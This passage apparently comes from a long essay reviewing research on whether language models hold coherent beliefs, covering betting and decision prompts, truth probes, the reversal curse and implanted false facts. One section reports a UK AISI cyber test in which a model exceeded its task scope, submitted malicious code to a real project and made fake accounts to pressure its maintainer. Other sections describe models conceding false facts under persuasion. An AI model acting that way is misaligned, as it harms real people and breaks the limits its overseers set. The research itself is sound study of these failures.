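| Stated probability | 1 | Give the probability of disease as a number |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Choose from five options, "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges |
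| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20%, for example |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Decide, given that missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise |

The thresholds, costs and bets match one another. Someone who cares only about the average result should accept a bet that gains r points or loses 1 if r × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of winning. This is the same as:

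p > 1 / (r + 1)

The same condition determines whether to screen a patient when missing a sick one is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Someone with a credence of 25% should therefore say "no" to all three prompts at the 33.3% threshold and "yes" to all three at the 20% threshold.

Their statistical model supposes that a language model has one hidden credence, z, for each case. The chance that it says "yes" to decision prompt j depends on z in this way:

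logit Pr(yes to prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The positive number βⱼ sets how sharply the answer responds to the credence z. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine the tipping point, the credence at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each prompt has one α and one β for all cases, while z varies by case. The fit also requires the model's stated probability to equal z on average, which keeps z on the ordinary probability scale.

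For a prompt with a tipping point of 20%, the next table shows the chance of a "yes" at a low and a high value of β.

| Hidden credence | Chance of "yes" if β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 25% | 57% | 70% |
| 40% | 73% | 95% |

Weaker models' answers follow the credence loosely, as in the middle column, while stronger models' answers come closer to a firm rule of acting whenever the credence passes the tipping point.

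### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from about two-thirds of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. One test predicted all 13 decisions from the three questions about probability, and another did the reverse.

They scored the predictions in two ways. Concordance is how often the prediction was higher for a patient the model chose to screen than for one it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The most capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores rose broadly in line with general ability.

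For the best models, the stated probability alone achieves over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability would give more than 0.86.

A model can score high on these tests and still show framing effects, because every prompt has its own α and β. Suppose a model screens a patient once its credence reaches 20% but accepts the equivalent bet only at 40%. The fit would have a different tipping point for each prompt and would predict both kinds of answer well. High concordance shows only that the model's answers rank the cases in much the same order whatever the prompt.

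Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test, in which all three framings share one α and one β and the formula includes the threshold the prompt implies. They fitted this version to two framings and predicted the third. They also predicted decisions in a domain left out of the fit. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before.

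If different prompts drew on different information about a case, one number per case would not be enough to predict a model's answers. One patient might seem likely to be ill when the prompt offers a bet and unlikely when it asks for a diagnosis, while another patient showed the opposite pattern. To check for this, Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number. This barely changed the accuracy of the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. Even for the weak models, whose answers one number predicts poorly, adding a second made little difference, so their inconsistency looks more like noise than like two steady views of the same patient. But Smolin and Wilder tested for a pattern that holds across many cases, and they could have missed a division that changes from one answer to the next.

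### A threshold, a cost or a bet

A model that follows its instructions should have a tipping point of 20% whether the prompt states that threshold, gives the equivalent costs or offers the equivalent bet, so differences between these tipping points measure framing effects. Smolin and Wilder compare a small model (Gemma 3 4B), a mid-sized one (Qwen3 32B) and a much stronger one (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra). Terra's tipping points came closest to the thresholds in the prompts, and framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. In weaker models, the tipping point differed systematically between framings and was often higher for bets.

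A higher tipping point for bets can be rational. A cautious person with a credence of 25% might decline a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1, although it gains a quarter of a point on average. But caution about bets doesn't explain why weak models also strayed from thresholds given explicitly in the prompt.

This gives a way to interpret a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1. If the model accepts such bets only when its credence is above, say, 70%, its answers still follow one credence, and the fault lies in the rule that turns that credence into a choice. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this is sometimes true of the less capable models. They describe such models as having degrees of belief that aren't necessarily probabilities.

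The tests use no threshold above one third, so they don't cover decisions that call for high confidence. Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which any of the model's 16 answers was in the wrong format, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but less than 1% for the two GPT-5.6 models. The scores of some weaker models may therefore make them look better than they are.

### How much depends on the reasoning

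A model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time. To measure how much this affects its answers, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without having to state a number. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and then five stated probabilities from each piece, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

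Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning also predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces, though the latter still had some predictive value. So instances of one model tend to have similar credences about a case, and each instance's credence becomes more definite as it reasons. An experimenter who tries each wording once could easily mistake a difference in reasoning for an effect of framing. The figure of one half may not hold for the strongest models, since neither of these two models is among them.

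### Forecasting an event and recalling a fact

All 16 prompts supply the evidence the model has to weigh, including the patient's age, weight and medical history, whether the model has to state a probability or accept a bet. Jack's difficulty with his neighbour was different because he had to retrieve the fact from memory, and only one of two cues worked. The study doesn't test this kind of retrieval, so a model could answer all 16 prompts consistently and still retrieve a fact from one cue but not another.

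A hidden credence may also be the wrong kind of quantity for describing recall. If someone is 40% confident that a player is a werewolf, that number predicts how they will answer a question about likelihood, how they will bet and how they will vote. But Jack replies instantly to one question and groans at the other, and no single credence that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H predicts both responses.

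The prompts don't vary the alternatives either. Each concerns a yes-or-no event, and the five probability ranges are levels of confidence in that event, not different possibilities for the patient. The results therefore don't show whether a model's favourite changes when someone splits or merges the options, as people's favourites do in the crowded lottery. They are good evidence that the strongest models have steady credences about yes-or-no events when the evidence is in the prompt, but weak evidence about anything a model has to remember.

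### Stated probabilities and decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probability captures everything its decisions reflect. They gave models 200 cases in each of four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, and repeated each case five times. They asked for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate context, asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

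Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of being ill but diagnoses only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect information missing from the 30% estimate. Yamin and colleagues found some sign of this in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much the missing information mattered, they predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the average reduction in error from adding the decision.

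| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The averages for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are uncertain enough to be consistent with no improvement, so for these models the stated probability was a fairly good but imperfect summary. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the model's choices clearly moved towards a diagnosis as its stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this pattern, and in the remaining one, Llama on the fever cases, the choices moved the other way.

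The same researchers reworded the request for a probability by telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reporting. They compared how much this changed the answers with how much answers to the original wording varied when repeated. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two were about the same size, so the new wording had no effect beyond the usual variation. Llama's answers shifted substantially more. A simple count of conflicting answers does not include this comparison.

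Steady probabilities can still fail to fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance of a high blood-sugar reading at 60%, and the chance of diabetes at 40% given a high reading and 10% given a normal one. Its overall probability of diabetes should then be:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

Yamin and colleagues asked models for all the parts of such sums and for the total. The mismatches were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the same kind of data, and the models that did well on the tests of decisions did not reliably do well on this one. Smolin and Wilder cite similar findings from *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2026). Such failures count against describing a model as an ideal reasoner, but they don't show that it lacks beliefs, since people's probabilities break the same rules.

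An earlier study found worse results on betting. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's odds and asked them to bet to maximise a stated payoff. Every model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the two GPT-4o models bet against their own confidence more than half the time. Most of the models had handled a warm-up bet on a fair coin perfectly or nearly so, which makes it less likely that they misunderstood the task.

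Picking the right side of a market is harder than accepting or declining a bet, however. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 90%, the model should bet against the event, even though it rates the event as likely. A model that backs whichever outcome it rates likelier will get this wrong. Seeing the odds might also move the model's estimate part of the way towards the market's, but that alone should make its bets smaller without changing which side is better. Each model's bets were similar under two different payoff rules, with a correlation of about 0.9 in their direction, so the bets followed something stable that the model's stated confidence didn't capture.

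Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer, and told them to use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, though some barely did. Across all the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. (A model is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.) A model can therefore report its confidence accurately without acting on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same pattern for abstaining. Models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was so high that they should have declined.

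Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind those of late 2026. Smolin and Wilder's better results may reflect progress in the models, but their task was also easier, because it fixed the side of each bet and had no market price.

### Facts under pressure

A user's repeated objections are also part of the framing. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A sensible believer should change an answer more readily when less confident in it, and most models did so to a moderate degree. The GPT-4o models did this best, and the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open ones.

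Sokol and colleagues applied far more pressure on facts such as the shape of the Earth. Appeals to trust were enough to make all eight of the 2025 models give way. Some of the 2026 models held out even against the argument about their training. These gave way once the researchers stopped answering the model's points and instead described its pattern of debating, for example by saying that it always conceded a little and then found a graceful way to stop.

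Because the researchers refined their prompts until they found tactics that worked, the results show that each model can be made to give way, not how often it would. The responses they counted as giving way also vary considerably. In one published exchange about the Moon landings, a model called it "reasonable" to accept the false claim but did not assert it. In another, DeepSeek Reasoner said outright that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us".

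It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. Sokol and colleagues describe their results chart as showing every conversation continuing for all 20 turns, with some models later returning to the true claim, but they describe their method as stopping each conversation as soon as the model gave way. This matters because a model that wavers once and recovers is more stable than one that goes on defending a flat Earth. They also didn't try the same tactics on trivial facts, so their results can't show whether models give up "2 + 2 = 4" less readily than the name of a minor river.

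Training may explain part of the improvement between the two groups of models. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users whatever the facts, and that Anthropic later described similar training for Claude Opus 4.7. Such training might teach a model to resist familiar kinds of pressure without making it steadier in general. To find out, a researcher would have to test the model with tactics and facts that the training did not cover.

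Milder prompts can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it otherwise knows the answer. For instance, a prompt might attribute a wrong answer to an encyclopaedia before asking who makes a particular car. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) found that such additions change both the model's output and its internal representations of the competing answers.

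### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

In the experiments on betting and diagnosis, a gap between words and choices harms nobody. A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused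 no real-world harm.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were simulated, it acted in line with its beliefs, and its mistake was factual. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a simulation with no internet connection.

When a task's text becomes too long for the context window, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

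The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behavior. It took about four additions, on average, before the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The two conditions, like the two questions about the courts, differ only at the end. So even if the believer is an instance of the model, the same believer was disposed both to call the attack harmful and to carry it out.

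The gap doesn't show that the model's beliefs were divided, because actions also depend on what an agent wants. Mythos 5 might have registered that the maintainer was real and given the harm too little weight. The explicit instruction stopped 22 of 25 attacks, whereas 16 pieces of factual information had stopped none, which fits a model that gives instructions more weight than harm. But its reasoning often contained bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which a model indifferent to harm would not need. In one, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", since all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured continuing the task. They acknowledge that a model's written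 reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they said that attacking would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A model might accept that a person is real without connecting this with harm, or the reverse, so a single question is a poor measure of what the model takes to be true.

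All of these results come from hacking exercises, where a model has some reason to expect simulated targets. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because its reasoning referred so often to being in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked, was the only model without the gap. Its reasoning also showed more suspicion that the exercise was testing its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to tasks it believes are real.

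## What happens inside a model when its answers shift?

The experiments so far record only what models write and do. Mythos 5's conflicting answers and actions could look the same whether its weights held two conflicting bodies of information or one body that the model used only for some prompts. Fragmentation theories such as Bendaña and Mandelbaum's make claims about how a mind stores and accesses information, so testing them on a model requires looking inside it.

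A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces activations, a list of numbers for each token that is often thousands long, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast activations, which belong to the current computation, with the weights, which hold what the model has learned in training. An answer could therefore shift because the weights store conflicting information separately for different settings. It could also shift without separate storage, either because only some prompts bring a piece of information from the weights into the activations or because the final step turns similar activations into different words.

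### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, they record the activations h₁ to hₙ for many statements that they have labelled true or false, then search for numbers w₁ to wₙ and b that make this score high for the true statements and low for the false ones:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The numbers w₁ to wₙ define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. They then test the probe on new statements, often measuring its success by the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is the same as Smolin and Wilder's concordance. An AUC near 0 means that the probe nearly always scores false statements above true ones.

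A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but the model may never use it. The probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and see whether the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. They can remove the part of the activations that lies along a direction, strengthen it (steering), or replace a set of activations with those from another prompt (activation patching).

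### Truth probes under a new framing

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that early truth probes often failed when researchers added "not" to the statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the model than on the type of probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and showed that the failures also depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0. These probes may have detected only whether the city and country matched, since a match makes the first kind of sentence true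 and the second kind false. By the middle layers, one probe worked for both kinds of sentence.

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost perpendicular, and in some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was present. Different wordings of the request for a judgement gave closely aligned directions, so adding a request changed the truth direction much more than rewording it did. The experiment shows a difference in activations, which is compatible with the model storing a single fact about Paris.

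A probe trained in one setting can fail in another even when a single probe can work in both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time adding a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. On cases where the model switched to the user's answer, the same probes were close to guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the settings together did well in every one, so the earlier failure does not establish that the model represents truth separately when it is trying to please someone.

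A simplified case shows how both results can be true. Suppose one number in the activations is high for truths in every setting, and another is high for truths only in plain factual statements. A probe trained on factual statements can rely on either number. If it relies heavily on the second, it will fail in other settings, even though the first is still high for truths there.

Ying and colleagues also found a shared direction that the model may not use. Steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. Training also matters. Probes for factual kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on the cases of pleasing the user before Llama 70B was trained as a chat model, and 0.62 afterwards.

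The activations can also change during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and used a probe to rate how factual it was. Telling the model it was "opposite day" reversed the ratings, which suggested that the probe was tracking the expected answer instead of the true one, so they trained a new probe on examples with and without that instruction.

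They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious. The new probe still rated the true answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" as more factual, but its ratings flipped for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written on request changed the ratings much less. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

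Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. The weights stay the same throughout, and the ratings return when the role changes back, so the earlier information is not lost. A fragmentation theorist could treat each role as a fragment, but these fragments would share nearly all their general knowledge and differ only on the disputed topic. The experiment doesn't show whether the flipped representations cause the model's answers, because Lampinen and colleagues measured the representations after supplying the answer.

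### When the probe and the answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of probes with model answers, tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's own probabilities gave the right answer 84.1% of the time and a probe gave it 88.6% of the time. The paper found that in most disagreements either the probe or the model's output was uncertain. Each did better on some questions, and averaging the two raised accuracy to 90.5%. Other researchers had compared such gaps to lying, but Liu and colleagues attributed them to "different prediction pathways", meaning different routes by which one model reaches an answer.

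To compare the two routes fairly, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the right answer higher. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. A probe scored higher than any method based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

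Much of this kind of gap may arise at the last step. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half of the conclusions followed.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 50% correct |
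| A probe on its activations | AUC of 0.964 |
| The model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" | AUC of 0.887 |
| Answers after moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" | 81% correct |
| Answers after four worked examples in the prompt | 82% correct |

A model restricted to these two words answers "yes" whenever the difference between their output scores is above zero. If the difference is usually about 9 for valid arguments and 7 for invalid ones, a cut-off of 8 would separate them well, but a cut-off of zero makes every answer "yes". Villuri and colleagues found this pattern and corrected it by moving the cut-off to a value they had fitted on other arguments. The four worked examples had almost the same effect, shifting the differences to both sides of zero while mostly preserving their order.

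They also varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five small models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy depended largely on how far the scores were from the cut-off (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ordering of the arguments changed much less. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's behavioural finding that framing moved weak models' tipping points but left their ranking of cases largely intact. A bias towards "yes" could also explain why a model might say "Yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to its negation, though Villuri and colleagues did not test that example. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

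Probes don't always find hidden knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 0.6B model where an ant would end up after a long series of moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.58. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports that, on planning tasks, probes judged proposed answers correctly 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models themselves. Probe accuracy was 88% on one task but near 58% on several others, so many of the models' errors on those tasks were not cases of hidden knowledge.

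Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a much larger gap. Their prompts describe worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and ask a yes-or-no question about them. Across eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe identified the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang argue that models giving the same answer to everything can't explain this. But "yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the models' range. A misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no" could account for some of the gap.

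Their interventions on Qwen2.5 7B show how hard it is to establish that a model uses what a probe finds. They compared pairs of prompts that swapped cause and effect, and removed the direction that distinguished the prompts in one layer's activations. This reduced the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for each pair by 96%, whereas removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. The direction therefore affected the output, but adjusting the activations along it did not reliably change the model's answers. Replacing all of that layer's activations with those from a matching common-sense prompt corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, far more than random activations did. The information that decided these answers was evidently not confined to that direction.

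*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result on copying values. On trials that a model had answered wrongly, a probe recovered the correct value from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The value was present, but the probe alone can't show why the model chose another.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues offer better evidence that competing representations affect answers. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B misleading prompts, such as one calling New York the capital of France. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly copied its activations into a separate run that asked it to describe them, and counted how often each city appeared in the descriptions. The city that appeared more often predicted the final answer. Strengthening the representation of one answer led the model to choose it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. Both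 cities could be represented during the same piece of reasoning, and the prompt itself supplied New York, so this is competition within one context rather than between two separate stores.

### Facts that work in one direction

Jack could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in 23-H. Language models have a similar problem, which Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. After training on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", models often failed to say who directed the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test must use the correct inverse of the relation. For example, the inverse of "Ann is Ben's mother" is "Ben is Ann's child", not "Ben is Ann's mother".

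In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article, and as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned.

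Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Reasoning raised its score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference to the overall results in any of 104 statistical tests, though answers about individual facts could still have shifted. These results fit Yalcin's account fairly well, because "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" divide the possible worlds differently, while rewording either question doesn't change how it divides them. But his account doesn't explain why reasoning about the same question closes most of the gap.

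In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the connection in both directions and failed to retrieve it in one. But a model given a list of bands can check where each one played its first gig, using only the original direction. A model that reasons could also think of likely bands and check them one by one. The results therefore also fit a single store of facts that works in one direction, like a phone book used to find the owner of a number by looking up a short list of names.

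Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This is good evidence that models have trouble retrieving what they have encoded. But Calderon and colleagues define encoding by behaviour, so their results don't show how the weights hold a fact.

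Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) test storage more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with Barrington's name teaches it to predict the film from the director but not the director from the film. The researchers compared two methods that also require the model to fill in hidden words. The first lets it see the words on both sides of the gap, and the second adapts the idea to models that read only from left to right. The table shows how often models then answered reverse questions about facts they had seen only in the original direction.

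| Facts | Words on both sides visible | Left to right, with hidden words | Either method, if training never hides the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained in the ordinary way scored close to zero. The new methods worked only if the models were sometimes asked during training for the first name given the second (last column). The models seem to have learned the reverse connection separately instead of deriving it from the original.

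Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a link between the two directions inside the models. The activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. The researchers also trained a probe to tell whether two sets of activations came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. In the left-to-right models, the probe couldn't distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one. In the other models, it mostly confused the reverse with another fact about the same person or thing. They conclude that the models behave as if they store each direction as a separate entry.

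This is the most direct evidence for separate storage, but it has limits. The pretrained models were small, at 340 million and 4 billion parameters, and the probe could detect only linear connections. The activations also came from just before the model supplied the missing name. Since a fact and its reverse call for different names, their activations would probably differ somewhat even if they shared an entry. Finally, the two entries are consistent, whereas Lewis's fragments contained conflicting beliefs. Separate entries create a conflict only if something changes one without changing the other.

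### Changing what a model has learned

Editing a fact in a model can reveal whether the model stores the fact's consequences separately. If every answer came from one store, changing the fact should change all the answers that depend on it. Earlier research mostly checked whether an edited model repeated the new claim and drew simple inferences from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) went further in *Believe It or Not*, implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to the obviously false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it is inverse square).

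They compared three methods. The first asserted the claim in the instructions at the start of the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second, called mechanistic editing, altered the weights that link a subject to a fact. The third trained the model further on 40,000 artificial documents consistent with the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

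Mechanistic editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without a coherent set of consequences. A model that stored everything it knew about baking as a single set of possible worlds could not change this way. The result suggests that the weights hold related information separately enough for researchers to change some of it and leave the rest. It doesn't show that this information is grouped into larger fragments.

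The artificial documents spread the change much more widely. Slocum and colleagues tested models trained to accept false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave the models related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually used the false claim in both, except when it was egregiously false. Training on varied documents spread the change better than paraphrases of one description did, so part of the spread may reflect the range of contexts in the training data.

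The researchers also challenged the models by telling them they had recently learned something false, asking them to find errors in passages that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept all but the least plausible claims. In a separate test, making Qwen3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens had no consistent effect. Models that had received the claim only in their instructions used it readily but often dropped it when challenged.

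Standard truth probes did not distinguish these two kinds of model well, usually rating the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false in both. Lampinen and colleagues found that a prompt alone can reverse a probe's ratings, which is a reason for caution here. A model can therefore currently represent a claim as true and still give it up easily, whereas Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require some stability.

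Slocum and colleagues next tried a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and included 20 facts the model already held. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims as false, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have detected the style of the artificial documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

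A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It apparently still had the correct law from its original training. A follower of Lewis could say that one fragment guided its calculations and another guided its criticism. The request for criticism also implied that the passage contained a mistake, which could have led a model only moderately confident in the new law to reject it. But models with more plausible implanted claims usually failed to find the mistake when given the same request, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Slocum and colleagues' comparisons of the model's behaviour and activations don't settle whether its weights hold the two laws separately or hold one weakened law that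 some prompts override.

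## Which observations would decide between the accounts?

A model that calculates with a false law of gravity but rejects it when asked for criticism might have two belief fragments, answers to two different questions, or a belief it only half holds. It might also have a steady credence in each claim, including a moderate credence in the false law. Framing would then affect only how a credence leads to acceptance or rejection, either at random or through a bias such as a tendency to say "no".

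Ben's behaviour at the closed bridge showed that the first three accounts can fit anything if a theorist is free to add to them afterwards. The fourth can too, if a theorist is free to add a new bias for every answer. A fair test therefore fixes in advance where one fragment ends and another begins, which alternatives each question contains, which dispositions belong to the stereotype, and which single bias applies to every fact under each framing.

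### One fact under six framings

Suppose a model has read a little about Ilse Brandt, an invented painter. When a researcher asks for probabilities for her birthplace, the model gives 45% to Graz, 15% each to Linz, Salzburg and Vienna, and 10% to Innsbruck. The researcher then asks about her birthplace with a plain question and six other framings, using 100 new conversations for each.

| Framing | What the model has to answer | Answers favouring Graz |
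|---|---|---|
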